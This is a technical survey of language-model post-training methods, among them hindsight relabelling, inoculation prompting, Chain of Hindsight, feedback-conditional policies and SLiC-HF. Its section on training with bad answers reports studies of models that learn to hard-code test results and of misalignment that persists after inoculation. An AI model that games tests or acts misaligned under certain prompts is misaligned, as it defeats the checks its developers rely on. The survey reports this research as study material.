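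HiR is for requests with many constraints. Suppose a user wants a summary in three bullet points, under 60 words, that doesn't name the company. The model meets the first two constraints but names the company. An all-or-nothing reward gives this answer zero, and a weak model may rarely score higher. Developers can instead reward the fraction of constraints met, but a 70-word summary in three bullet points that doesn't name the company would also get two-thirds, so the reward doesn't distinguish which constraint each answer broke. HiR removes the unmet constraint from the instruction and gives the answer full reward for the shorter request. The original instruction and answer also stay in the training data with a reward of zero. The two instructions differ only in that constraint, so the model has to attend to it to tell them apart.

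The dataset contains 16,000 instructions, each with more than five constraints. Rules check constraints such as length, and a judge model, DeepSeek-V3.1, checks those on style or meaning. The policy writes six answers to each instruction, and the program selects two failed answers to replay. Early in training, the program favours answers the policy was uncertain about. Later, it gives more weight to answers that came close to meeting every constraint.

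The experiments covered three models of 3 to 7 billion parameters on seven benchmarks. On average, HiR beat reinforcement learning with the fractional reward by 3.6 points for Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-7B and by 2.4 points for Qwen3-4B. Choosing the failures at random reduced these gains by 1.0 to 1.8 points but still beat the fractional reward, so relabelling helps even without the selection rule. HiR also beat SFT and DPO in nearly every comparison. DPO did better on one benchmark with Qwen2.5-7B, although its training pairs came from other models or an earlier version of the model being trained.

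DeepSeek-V3.1 served as the judge in both training and evaluation, which could favour a method that learns the judge's habits. But HiR also scored 3.6 to 4.2 points higher than the fractional reward on IFBench, where programs can check the constraints, so learning the judge's habits is unlikely to explain the whole effect.

Relabelling inside reinforcement learning creates a mismatch, because the policy wrote the answer in response to a different instruction. *Hindsight policy gradients*, a 2017 paper that extended relabelling to the family of algorithms that includes PPO, corrects for this with probability ratios. For each step up to the current one, the exact correction divides the action's probability under the new instruction by its probability under the old one, then multiplies these ratios together. Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning*,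 show that this fails over long sequences. In their robot data the median product was about two trillionths, which leaves almost nothing to learn from. They use only the current step's ratio, whose median was 0.94, and accept some bias. HiR also uses a separate ratio for each token.

Xu and colleagues apply hindsight to models that control robots from camera images and written instructions. A robot told to put a green container in a bowl might put a roll of tape there instead. A separate vision-language model watches the video and names the task the robot completed, or reports that it accomplished nothing. The vision-language model then scores the other attempts in the group on the new task, because GRPO compares rewards within each group. In simulation, the method matched GRPO's final performance with about a fifth of the attempts. On a physical robot that started with no successes, 160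 attempts raised the success rate to 56%, compared with 22% for GRPO.

Relabelling has fewer uses in mathematics, since a wrong sum is still wrong under a more lenient instruction. But relabelling can work when the prompt names a target. *Bellman-Consistent Trajectory RL for LLM Arithmetic Reasoning* (2026) describes replacing the target in the prompt with the result that the model's steps reached, and training on the attempt as a success.

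### New goals for failed agents

HiR can only delete constraints that someone has already listed. For an *agent*, a model that carries out a task over many steps by browsing websites or using software tools, a suitable new goal may appear nowhere in the original request. *AgentHER* (Ding, 2026) gives the example of an agent that searches seven suppliers and finds one just above the price limit. The run fails but contains a complete comparison of the suppliers.

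AgentHER turns such runs into training data in four stages. It first classifies the failure and discards runs with serious reasoning errors. It then extracts what the agent found or achieved. In the third stage, GPT-4o-mini writes a new goal that these results satisfy, and Qwen2.5-72B checks whether the run would count as a success at that goal. If either model's confidence is too low, GPT-4o-mini tries again, with up to three attempts in total. The last stage saves the accepted pairs of runs and new goals for SFT and builds preference pairs for DPO. Each preference pair contains the same run twice, with the new goal as the preferred example and the old goal as the rejected one.

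For the main test, an agent based on GPT-3.5 produced 3,000 failed and 500 successful runs on 612 tasks from WebArena, a benchmark of realistic websites. Ding evaluated the trained models on 200 other tasks. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B:

| Training data | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| None | 8.2% |
| Failures with their original goals | 13.9% |
| Failures with a note that the attempt failed | 14.5% |
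| Successes only | 17.8% |
| AgentHER with random goals | 20.4% |
| AgentHER | 26.5% |

Three other models, including GPT-4o, scored 7.6 to 8.4 points higher than with training on successes only. On ToolBench, which tests the use of software tools, the gains ranged from 7.6 to 11.4 points.

Marking a run as a failure, as in the third row, is close to what HIR does when it relabels an answer as wrong. The mark added only 0.6 points, far less than a specific new goal did. The two experiments differ in many ways, including HIR's contrastive loss and repeated sampling, but AgentHER's results suggest that the content of the label matters more than the decision to keep failures.

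Runs paired with random goals gave a better result than successes alone, even though runs that don't satisfy their goals should be poor training data. Part of AgentHER's gain may therefore come from something other than correct goals, such as extra practice at operating websites.

Three annotators judged 97.1% of a sample of accepted WebArena goals to be valid. Without the confidence filter, 15% of the goals were invalid and the success rate dropped to 22.3%. Relabelling all 3,000 failed runs cost only $2.98. Repeating the process with fresh failures from the trained model raised the success rate only slightly, to 27.9% and then 28.2%. The share of failures that the program could relabel also fell with each round, because the better model's remaining failures came from harder tasks.

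### Training on bad answers

HIR teaches a model to give wrong answers on request, and some of that behaviour could leak into its ordinary answers. Research on *inoculation prompting* tests a very similar arrangement for a different purpose. When training data contain some unwanted behaviour, the developer adds an instruction that asks for it, hoping the model will connect the behaviour with the instruction and won't show it when the instruction is absent.

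In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a small Qwen model on programming answers that all cheated by hard-coding the result of the visible test. When the training prompts asked for code that passes only that test, the model cheated less on normal prompts than a model trained on the same answers without the request. With two of the four wordings they tried, it also solved more problems properly than it had before training. Unrelated instructions worked much worse. But in a test of undue agreement with users, replacing "Behave" with "Respond" in "Behave as if the above solution is correct" made the instruction far less effective.

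In a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English but still often used capitals. The researchers propose that the instruction makes the Spanish less surprising, so training changes the model's general behaviour less. By the same logic, HIR's label should help stop the model from learning to give wrong answers in general.

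The containment is incomplete. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, studied models that become broadly harmful after training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code. Inoculation removed the harmful answers on standard tests, but they returned when a prompt resembled the training instruction, even if it had the opposite meaning. This is a concern for HIR because its two instructions differ by a single word. However, HIR also trains on correct answers under the opposite instruction, and its examples come from the model itself. Dubiński and colleagues found that using the model's own outputs reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

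Adding good examples doesn't fully solve the problem either. Africa and Holmes (*Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, 2026) mixed in clean answers, some of them under prompts that negate the harmful instruction. When a user typed the original instruction, 12 to 32% of answers were still misaligned in the informative cases. Replacing the instruction with an invented token that users cannot type cut the rate to at most 8%, but the method failed on flattery and harassment. According to Africa and Holmes, Anthropic nonetheless used inoculation in high-risk parts of training for Claude Opus 4.6 and as a backup measure for Claude Mythos Preview.

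Reinforcement learning experiments have produced conflicting results. *Countdown-Code* (2026) reports that two Qwen models cheated on nearly every problem when given the training instruction and almost never without it. In the coding experiments of *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), models trained with inoculation still cheated on 23 to 45% of problems, depending on the prompt.

None of these experiments tested HIR itself, and a wrong answer to a logic puzzle is much milder than malicious advice. The risk also depends on how the developer writes the new label. HiR and AgentHER relabel failures with requests that a user might reasonably make, so they don't have to teach a model to do badly on purpose.

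## The case for learning from answers paired with feedback in words

People who compare two answers usually know more than which one is better. They may notice that one summary leaves out the writer's question and that the other covers everything but rambles. A preference label omits this detail, and so does HIR's relabelled instruction, which records only whether an answer was right. Several methods include the feedback itself in the training data. They use ordinary next-token prediction and rely on the pretrained language model already understanding a phrase like "a more helpful answer".

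### Tokens that stand for quality

Researchers conditioned models on the quality of their output before they tried describing that quality in words. Decision Transformer, a 2021 method for learning from recorded behaviour, trains a network to predict each action from the situation and the total reward that followed, known as the *return*. To get good behaviour, a user then asks for a high return. *RvS* (2021) places many such methods in a common framework, in which the policy receives the current situation and a desired outcome, either a goal or an amount of reward.

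*Quark* (Lu, Welleck and colleagues, 2022) applied the idea to text. It scores a model's outputs, sorts them by reward into five equal-sized groups, and puts a special token for the group in front of each prompt. The model learns to reproduce every output given its prompt and token, with a KL penalty for moving away from the original model. *Quark* then prompts the model with the highest group's token to collect new outputs, and repeats the cycle.

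Given prompts from a collection that tends to provoke offensive text, GPT-2 wrote at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts for 52% of prompts. Quark reduced this to 3.5% and PPO to 4.4%. However, the classifier that measured toxicity had also supplied the reward. Human raters saw no overall difference between the two methods on these prompts, judging each less toxic than the other in 12% of comparisons.

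In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) placed one of just two tokens, for good or bad, before every sentence during pretraining. Their 124-million-parameter model, prompted with the token for good text, had an average toxicity score of 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 after ordinary pretraining. Adding the tokens only in a later fine-tuning stage reduced offensive text much less.

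### Chain of Hindsight

*Chain of Hindsight aligns Language Models with Feedback* (Liu, Sferrazza and Abbeel, 2023) labels answers with words instead of special tokens, which have no meaning until training gives them one. Chain of Hindsight (CoH) puts both answers of a preference pair into one training text. For the question "How can you explain neural networks to a 6-year-old?", the text contains the question, then "Bad:" and the rejected answer, then "Good:" and the preferred answer. When the model predicts the preferred answer, it can already see a worse one labelled as bad.

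The model trains on these sequences much as it did in pretraining, except that the loss skips the feedback:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CoH}} = -\sum_t m_t \log \pi(z_t \mid z_{<t})$$

Here $z$ is the whole sequence, and $m_t$ is 1 for answer tokens and 0 for feedback tokens. Without this mask, the model would also learn to write labels such as "Bad:", which would get in the way when people use it. Liu and colleagues also say they average the loss over the last answer in the sequence, so it is unclear how much the model trains on the earlier answer.

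When the model sees one answer while learning another, it could lower its loss by copying the earlier one, because the two answers in a pair often share much of their wording, especially in Anthropic's dialogue data. To discourage this, the program hides a random 0 to 5% of the preceding tokens. It also mixes in ordinary pretraining text so that the model keeps its general abilities.

In use, the model receives the prompt and the word "Good", with no bad answer to improve on, so the comparison can help only through what the model learned from it during training. Some of the templates prepare the model for this by putting the good answer first, so that it learns to write one from just the prompt and the label.

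The label is also relative, since "Good" only means better than the other answer in the pair. In the three-answer example from the opening section, suppose the program draws pairs of different answers from the reference model and the judge always picks the better one. B wins two-thirds of these pairs and C wins a third, because most pairs are B against A. A model that learned this distribution exactly would usually answer B when asked for a good answer, even though C is better.

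### How CoH compared with PPO

Liu and colleagues trained on three collections of human comparisons, covering answers to questions, dialogues and the Reddit summaries collected by Stiennon and colleagues. Their base models were GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, and Meta's OPT. They do not specify which of the two produced the answers in their human study. They hired 75 raters, who compared CoH with one other method at a time and could declare a tie. For dialogue, the raters read existing conversations with the assistant's replies replaced by the model's.

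The table gives the percentage of comparisons each side won, and the rest were ties. Conditional SFT puts a label before a single answer, much like the control tokens above. SFT with unlikelihood also trains the model to make rejected answers less probable.

| Rival | Summaries: CoH | Summaries: rival | Dialogue: CoH | Dialogue: rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 45.3 | 30.8 | 36.9 | 23.4 |
| SFT | 44.0 | 28.2 | 39.4 | 19.1 |
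| Conditional SFT | 42.3 | 29.6 | 36.8 | 22.1 |
| SFT with unlikelihood | 61.7 | 21.4 | 56.0 | 13.9 |

The result against conditional SFT is the best evidence for putting two answers in one sequence, because CoH and conditional SFT are otherwise very similar. The result against PPO is harder to interpret. On summaries, CoH led PPO by 14.5 points and SFT by 15.8, which suggests that PPO had barely improved on SFT. Stiennon and colleagues had found a large improvement on the same task. Liu and colleagues say they tuned PPO for the best possible results, but their PPO run may still have been weak.

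CoH provides limited evidence for feedback in words. Its program filled in templates such as "a good summary is" or "you are a respectful and unbiased assistant" according to which answer had won, and no one wrote comments on individual answers. When Liu and colleagues compared these templates with plain good and bad labels, 74.3% of the comparisons were ties. The templates won 15.1% and the plain labels 10.6% according to their table, but 14.1% and 11.6% according to their text. Plain labels also beat PPO, by 42.4% to 32.1%. Most of CoH's advantage therefore seems to come from showing the model labelled pairs, regardless of how the labels are worded.

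The results also depended on model size. The smallest models did slightly worse with CoH than with SFT, and only larger models did better with CoH. This fits the idea that the method depends on how well a model already understands language. On a broad set of standard benchmarks, CoH barely changed GPT-J's average score, which was 40.60 before training and 40.95 after.

Liu and colleagues also asked the models to improve their own summaries twice in a row. The CoH model's summaries got better each time, while the PPO model's did not. CoH trains a model for this kind of revision, since many of its training sequences show a weak answer followed by a better one.

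### Training on a rewritten answer

CoH can only teach answers already in the data, whereas *imitation learning from language feedback* (ILF) uses criticism to create new ones. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023) first have an instruction-following version of GPT-3 summarize a Reddit post. A person comments on the summary's most important shortcoming. The model then uses the post, summary and comment to write five new versions, and rates how well each one follows the comment. Finally, SFT trains GPT-3 to write the best version from the post alone. The final model's prompt doesn't include the comment, so users don't have to supply feedback.

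Scheurer and colleagues derive this procedure from a target distribution in which an answer's probability grows exponentially with its reward, as in the optimum of RLHF. No one can sample from that target directly, so they use the comment to draw samples closer to it. But the derivation assumes that every rewrite was equally likely, and then keeps only the best one. It explains why the method is reasonable but doesn't guarantee that the method reaches the target.

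With 5,000 comments, raters preferred ILF's summaries to human ones 31.3% of the time. SFT on the human summaries reached 28.9%, and SFT on the uncorrected GPT-3 summaries reached 27.3%. With standard errors of 1.7 points, ILF's small lead over SFT on human summaries may be due to chance. The human summaries were much better than those in Stiennon and colleagues' study, where the small policy reached 61%. Scheurer and colleagues had commissioned new ones, which raters preferred to the original posters' summaries 72% of the time.

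Scheurer and colleagues also trained a reward model on ordinary comparisons, had the original model write 64 summaries of each post, and kept the one with the highest score. This beat every fine-tuned model but took much more computation for each summary. Choosing the best of 64 summaries from the ILF model instead raised the win rate to 50.8%, level with the human writers. That figure comes from a separate round of ratings, but it suggests that models learn different things from comments than from comparisons.

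The comments accounted for only part of the improvement. When GPT-3 tried again without seeing a comment, raters preferred the new summary to the old one 59.4% of the time. With the comment, the figure rose to 63.9%, and choosing the best of five rewrites raised it to 69.1%. The comment had a clearer effect on whether the rewrite fixed the main problem, which happened 49.6% of the time with the comment and 30.8% without it.

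In early 2023, only a very large model could follow written feedback. On a simple test that asked models to remove particular offensive words from a sentence, GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters produced exactly the right sentence 38.5% of the time, compared with 8.2% for the version with 6.7 billion parameters.

Chen, Scheurer and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Code Generation by Training with Natural Language Feedback*, got around this by training a separate model to do the rewriting. They worked with CodeGen, an open model with 6.1 billion parameters, on short Python problems. For problems that CodeGen had failed in all 30 attempts, people explained what was wrong with one of its programs and corrected it with as few edits as possible. The researchers used examples from 44 of these problems to train a copy of CodeGen to repair programs using such explanations. The copy then rewrote programs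 for 128 other problems, and the rewrites that passed all the tests provided 78 examples for training the original model.

Training on those 78 examples raised CodeGen's first-attempt success rate from 26% to 36%. Training on human-written corrections for the same problems gave 33%, and training on the dataset's official solutions gave 22%, below the original 26%. Chen and colleagues suggest that the official solutions are harder to learn from because they look less like CodeGen's own code. The test set had only 100 problems, so the gap between 36% and 33% is too small to rely on.

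When InstructGPT wrote both the comments and the rewrites, the success rate was at most 25% in the main comparison. It sometimes responded to a broken program with "Great job!", and its comments covered fewer of the bugs than human comments did. Current models are much better critics, so this result is weak evidence about automated feedback today. Human feedback was expensive, at $23 and an average of 27 minutes per annotated program. Self-distillation, covered in a later section, also uses feedback to produce better targets, but applies it to the model's fresh answers during training.

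### The feedback-conditional policy

In September 2025, Luo, Liu and colleagues returned to putting feedback in the prompt in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, this time with a separate comment on every answer. They object to scalar rewards because a single number can hide large differences between answers. A judge might give 0.8 both to an answer that is "redundant but correct" and to one that is "compact but has many typos". Some comments, such as "I'm not sure, maybe try again?", have no obvious score. Rewards from different tasks may also be on different scales, since praise is easier to earn on a simple sum than on a hard programming problem.

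A *feedback-conditional policy* (FCP) learns to produce an answer given the comment it received. In the offline stage, a reference model answers a set of prompts and a judge comments on each answer. The policy then trains with the usual supervised loss to reproduce each answer, given the comment followed by the prompt. To get a good answer later, the user puts praise where the comment would be.

The connection to RLHF follows from Bayes' rule. Let $p(c \mid x, y)$ be the probability that the judge makes comment $c$ about answer $y$. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, supervised training reproduces the distribution of answers that received each comment:

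$$\pi_{\text{FCP}}(y \mid x, c) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; p(c \mid x, y)}{p(c \mid x)}$$

The denominator is the overall chance that an answer from the reference model receives the comment. Now let $c$ be praise, written $c^+$, and recall that the optimum of the KL-penalised objective multiplies each reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and divides by $Z(x)$. Since $p(c^+ \mid x, y) = e^{\log p(c^+ \mid x, y)}$, the two formulas match if

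$$r(x, y) = \log p(c^+ \mid x, y), \qquad \beta = 1, \qquad Z(x) = p(c^+ \mid x)$$

Asking for praise therefore gives the same policy as maximising the log-probability of praise with a KL penalty of strength 1.

Reinforcement learning minimises the KL divergence between the policy and this optimum, averaged over the policy's own answers. Supervised learning minimises the divergence in the opposite direction, averaged over answers in the data. Both reach the same policy if the model can represent it exactly. When it can't, supervised learning tends to spread probability over everything in the data, while reinforcement learning may settle on a few high-scoring answers. Luo and colleagues choose supervised learning because it needs only samples of the judge's comments. Reinforcement learning would require the exact probability of each comment, which no one can calculate for a human judge.

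The earlier figures for HIR's labels in the three-answer example come from the same formula. Multiplying each answer's reference probability by its chance of praise gives 0.12, 0.15 and 0.09, and dividing each product by their sum, 0.36, gives the policy after one round.

| Answer | Chance of praise | Reference model | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.600 | 0.333 | 0.133 |
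| B | 0.5 | 0.300 | 0.417 | 0.417 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.100 | 0.250 | 0.450 |
| Good answers overall | | 36% | 50% | 64% |

The last column shows the online stage. The model answers prompts that ask for praise, the judge comments on these answers, and the model trains on the answers and comments together. The policy from the first round replaces the reference model, so the judge's probabilities are applied a second time and the original weights become 0.6 × 0.2², 0.3 × 0.5² and 0.1 × 0.9². After $k$ rounds each probability is raised to the power $k$, which is the same as setting β to 1/$k$. A third round would bring good answers to 74%. The number of rounds therefore has the same role as the KL coefficient in RLHF.

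### Tests on reasoning

Luo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a base model from Alibaba, on mathematics problems and separately on general reasoning questions. GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, judged each answer with a casual comment in the style of a user, a more precise comment in the style of a professional reviewer, and a score from 0 to 10. FCP normally used the reviewer-style comments, and GRPO trained on the scores. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics tests and three general reasoning tests.

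| Training | Mathematics | General reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0 | 38.7 |
| SFT on correct answers only | 30.4 | 44.6 |
| FCP, offline | 28.8 | 43.5 |
| FCP with online rounds | 38.7 | 47.8 |
| GRPO | 38.4 | 43.9 |
| SFT on correct answers, then GRPO | 37.1 | 47.5 |

FCP with online rounds performed about as well as the best GRPO run on both kinds of task. Its 0.3-point lead in mathematics is far smaller than the effect of routine settings. Accuracy was 38.7 with four updates on each batch of samples, but 35.3 with one update per batch and smaller batches. With the latter settings, replacing the reviewer's comments with the casual ones lowered accuracy to 32.8, still well above the untrained model's.

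In offline training, FCP did slightly worse than imitating only the correct answers. Including the wrong answers with criticism of them brought no visible benefit at that stage, and most of the improvement in mathematics came from the online rounds.

The experiment also used verification and filtering, although Luo and colleagues write that FCP needs no verifier and no data filtering. The judge could see the correct answer to each question. In the offline stage, the program dropped questions that the model always got right or always got wrong, and drew one correct and one incorrect answer for each remaining question. The results show that a model can learn about as well from verdicts in words as from scores when the judge has the correct answers, but not that it can do so when the judge lacks them.

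FCP learned to respond to the comment in its prompt. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, the offline model scored 68.5% when the prompt contained praise such as "accurate and clear" and 17.1% when it contained harsh criticism. The untrained model scored 63.8%. When the comment mentioned superfluous code, 74.3% of answers contained code, compared with 22.7% when it contained praise. Qwen's own instruction-tuned model scored between 76% and 78% whatever the comment.

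Criticism thus lowered accuracy by nearly 47 points, while praise raised it by less than 5. The derivation would predict a much larger gain from praise. If the judge praises every correct answer and no wrong one, the formula gives wrong answers a probability of zero, so a model that matched it would solve every problem it had any chance of solving before. But the judge had the solution, whereas on a new problem the model has to work out for itself which answer deserves praise. The equivalence with RLHF describes what perfect training would produce, and we can infer little from it about how close a real network will come.

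Praise in words can also push a model towards unwanted behaviour. When the favourable comments included remarks on brevity, such as "concise", the model's answers became shorter over the online rounds and training grew unstable. The formula offers a possible explanation. If two answers are equally correct, and the judge writes "correct and concise" about the short one 80% of the time and about the long one 40% of the time, each round doubles the odds in favour of the short answer, so after five rounds they have grown 32-fold. Luo and colleagues removed comments about length from the prompts, after which answers became steadily longer, as they do under GRPO. This kept training stable, but someone had to decide which parts of the feedback to include in the prompts.

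### Luck and rare outcomes

Researchers who studied Decision Transformer and related methods found two general weaknesses in learning from outcomes. *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues, 2022) starts from the same use of Bayes' rule, with a numerical return in place of the comment. *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also expresses the resulting policy as the recorded behaviour reweighted towards actions that led to the requested return.

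This approach can fail because an action can lead to a high return by luck. Suppose one action always gives a return of 0.9, and another gives 1 with a probability of 10% and otherwise 0. If a user asks for a return of 1, the policy will always choose the second action, because only that action ever gave 1. Its average return is then 0.1 instead of 0.9. More data doesn't help, since the policy has learned the conditional distribution correctly. Asking for 0.9 would solve this case, but Brandfonbrener and colleagues construct another in which no requested return leads to the best policy.

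They also prove a limit on how far the policy can fall short of the return it was asked for:

$$\text{requested return} - \text{achieved return} \;\le\; \epsilon \left(\frac{1}{\alpha} + 2\right) H^2$$

Here $H$ is the number of steps, $\epsilon$ is the largest chance that the environment responds to an action in an unexpected way, and $\alpha$ is the share of recorded attempts that achieved the requested return. The result assumes that the requested return shrinks at each step by the reward already received. If the environment is fully predictable, $\epsilon$ is zero and the policy achieves the requested return, provided that return appears in the data.

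Even in a predictable environment, a finite dataset may contain hardly any successful attempts. Brandfonbrener and colleagues describe a task of $H$ steps in which return-conditioned learning needs roughly $10^{H/2}$ recorded attempts to improve on the policy that produced them, or ten billion for 20 steps. Return-conditioned learning scores each attempt as a whole, so it generally can't combine the good parts of different attempts, as methods that estimate the value of individual steps can.

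Much of the argument about luck doesn't apply to writing a single answer. Adding a token produces the old text plus that token, so nothing unpredictable happens until the judge reads the answer. Lu and colleagues therefore treat the whole output as one action. The judge can still be inconsistent, though. In the three-answer example, A keeps a third of the probability after one round because the judge praises it one time in five. Further rounds reduce this error, since an answer that was praised by accident would have to be praised by accident again.

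Extra rounds don't help when only risky answers earn the highest praise. Suppose the judge always calls a solid answer "good", but calls a daring one "brilliant" 10% of the time and "wrong" the rest. A policy asked for a brilliant answer will always choose the daring one. If "good" is worth 0.9, "brilliant" 1 and "wrong" 0, a reward model would score the solid answer higher, because it learns the average for each answer. FCP's experiments couldn't reveal much of this weakness, since the judge was given the correct answers. Ordinary preference data are much noisier, because labellers often disagree.

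Longer interactions bring back the original problem. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) lists conversation among the tasks whose outcomes depend on chance. A vague answer may lead to a successful conversation because the user happened to ask the right follow-up question, and an agent may succeed because a website happened to show the right page. The paper's method groups attempts by what the policy did, ignoring how the environment responded, and labels each attempt with its group's average return. In Connect Four, against an opponent that moves partly at random, this raised the average result from 0.80 to 0.99 out of 1. For single answers, a developer could similarly collect several judgements of each answer and condition on their average, though this would bring back the numerical score that FCP was meant to avoid.

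Rare outcomes are just as much a problem when feedback is in words. For a single answer, $\alpha$ is the chance that the reference model earns the requested praise. If that chance is one in a hundred, there is a 92% chance that none of eight samples will earn it. FCP's offline stage avoided the hardest cases by dropping questions that the model never got right. The online rounds make praise more common, which is consistent with their large effect on accuracy, but like reinforcement learning, they still need some successes to start from.

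Luo and colleagues hope that language will fill some of these gaps. Image generators can draw a banana surfing on the ocean after training only on pictures of bananas and pictures of surfers. Similarly, they suggest, a model trained on some answers described as "correct but verbose" and others described as "concise but wrong" might produce one that is both correct and concise. Return-conditioned methods generally fail at this kind of recombination, although they condition on a number, which carries much less structure than a sentence. The experiments show that the model's answers fit comments like those in its training data, but they don't test unseen combinations.

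Rewriting is a more direct way to reach rare answers, because a critic can say what to change. Chen and colleagues gave their rewriting model 128 problems for which CodeGen had failed all 30 attempts at each. With a person's comment on one of the failed programs for each problem, the model found a correct solution to 61% of them.

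## The case for calibrating sequence likelihoods: SLiC-HF

Written criticism helps most when a model can't yet produce a good answer. But often the model's samples already include good answers, and it just gives them too little probability. Sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC) trains the model on pairs of answers until it gives the better one a higher probability. The judge only has to pick the better answer in each pair.

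### Ranking by similarity to a reference

The approach grew out of research on summarising news articles. *BRIO* (Liu, Liu et al., 2022) tested how well a model's likelihoods track the quality of its summaries. BART, a pretrained model, generated several summaries of each article, and the paper compared the probabilities of those with the highest and lowest ROUGE scores. ROUGE measures how much wording a summary shares with one written by a person. BART assigned the better summary a higher probability only 54.8% of the time, barely above chance.

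BRIO trains the model on its own ranked candidates. For every pair, the model learns to give the better candidate a higher length-adjusted log-probability, by a margin that grows with the distance between the two in the ranking. After training, the model ordered 79.6% of the pairs correctly, and the ROUGE-1 score of its summaries rose from 44.3 to 47.8 out of 100.

Zhao and colleagues published SLiC later in the same year. They first fine-tune a model as usual, then have it write several candidates for each training input. They then continue training so that the model assigns higher likelihood to candidates more similar to the target text. They measure similarity by comparing the model's internal representations of the two texts over spans of one to eight tokens. This measure adds little computation and avoids training directly on ROUGE, which they use for evaluation. Ranking by ROUGE worked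 about equally well.

They also compared four losses. The simplest used only the order of two candidates, while the others also used the size of the difference, the order of the whole list, or the average similarity. The simplest loss improved on ordinary fine-tuning by 4.3%, and the other three by 3.5 to 3.6%. These gaps are small, but they suggest training loses little by ignoring how much better one candidate is than the other.

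After calibration, beam search also kept producing better text as it tracked more candidates, up to the 20 tested, and it no longer needed a correction for length. The share of Reddit summaries with a repeated phrase fell from 0.90% to 0.12%. The benefits persisted as models grew from 50 million to 2 billion parameters. On a collection of BBC articles, the largest calibrated model matched the ROUGE-2 score of a model with 268 billion parameters.

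Similarity to a reference is a good target only if the reference is good. A summary that improves on the reference loses credit for differing from it, which is a serious drawback with Reddit posts, whose original summaries are often mediocre.

### The SLiC-HF loss

In 2023, Zhao and colleagues replaced similarity with human preference and called the new method SLiC-HF, for "human feedback". It minimises

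$$\mathcal{L} = \max\big(0,\; \delta - \log \pi(y_w \mid x) + \log \pi(y_l \mid x)\big) \;-\; \lambda \log \pi(y_{\text{ref}} \mid x)$$

The first term is a *hinge loss*. It is zero when the preferred answer's log-likelihood exceeds the rejected answer's by at least the margin δ, and otherwise it equals the shortfall. The second term is the SFT loss on a target answer $y_{\text{ref}}$, weighted by λ. It keeps the policy close to the SFT model, much as a KL penalty does, but doesn't need a second copy of the model in memory.

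In the three-answer example from the opening section, the SFT model gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If a judge prefers C to A and the margin is 1, the hinge loss is 1 − log 0.1 + log 0.6 = 2.79. The loss falls to zero once C is 2.72 times as likely as A, because the natural logarithm of 2.72 is 1. If B stays at 0.3, this happens when C reaches 0.51 and A falls to 0.19. The judge would then approve 65% of the model's answers, up from 36%.

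While the pair falls short of the margin, each training step moves the model in the direction

$$\nabla \log \pi(y_w \mid x) - \nabla \log \pi(y_l \mid x) + \lambda \nabla \log \pi(y_{\text{ref}} \mid x)$$

The first two parts have the form of a REINFORCE update with a weight of +1 for the preferred answer and −1 for the rejected one. These weights stay the same however badly the model misranks the pair. Once the pair reaches the margin, both weights drop to zero and only the SFT part remains. DPO's weights shrink gradually as the model's ranking improves. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version of DPO without this weighting could make the language model degenerate, so a method with constant weights needs some other way to stop, which the margin provides in SLiC-HF.

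The hinge loss depends only on the ratio between the two likelihoods, so it would also be zero if C fell to 0.027 and A to 0.01. B would then have probability 0.963, and the judge would approve only 51% of answers. With real text, the freed probability could go to answers that no one has compared. The SFT term works against this, and a later section examines how far likelihoods fall in practice.

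### Two sources of pairs

The direct variant of SLiC-HF trains on existing human comparisons. Zhao and colleagues used about 64,000 comparisons from the Reddit project of Stiennon and colleagues, whose labellers had compared summaries from several other models. This variant is almost as simple as SFT, but it proved unstable. The loss fell as expected, but the summaries kept getting longer. The researchers suspect that the other models' summaries differed too much from their own model's. Even the direct variant relied on a ranking model in this experiment, because the researchers used one to pick the best checkpoint.

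The loss may also favour longer summaries. If every token has a probability of 0.5, a 30-token summary has a log-likelihood 6.9 lower than a 20-token one. The hinge loss is then zero if the judge prefers the shorter summary and 7.9 if it prefers the longer one, so the model learns mostly from pairs in which the longer summary won. This can't be the whole explanation, since the other variant uses the same loss and its training converged.

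In the other variant, sample-and-rank, the SFT model writes eight summaries of each training post, and a ranking model compares them in a knockout tournament. Four first-round comparisons, two semi-finals and a final produce seven preference pairs. The winner appears in three pairs, always as the preferred summary, while the four first-round losers appear in only one pair each.

The ranking model was an 11-billion-parameter version of T5, an open Google model that turns one text into another. It takes a post with two summaries and outputs "A" or "B". Zhao and colleagues also trained a reward model of the same size, which takes a post with one summary and outputs "Good" or "Bad", with the probability of "Good" as the score. The ranking model agreed with held-out human comparisons 73.2% of the time, and the reward model 71.3%. The researchers argue that turning human judgements into individual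 scores adds noise, because people judged these summaries in pairs. They suspect that PPO's value network adds more, because predicting the quality of a half-written summary is hard even for people.

### Results on Reddit summaries

The policy in the main experiments was a T5 model with 770 million parameters. The table shows how often the ranking model ranked the policy's summaries above those written by the original posters, which averaged 27 words.

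| Training | Average words | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 23.6 | 44.96% |
| More SFT, on summaries that people had preferred | 31.2 | 51.65% |
| More SFT, on the best of eight samples | 28.3 | 65.43% |
| SLiC-HF, direct | 41.0 | 82.92% |
| SLiC-HF, sample-and-rank with the reward model | 38.4 | 82.42% |
| SLiC-HF, sample-and-rank with the ranking model | 38.0 | 86.21% |

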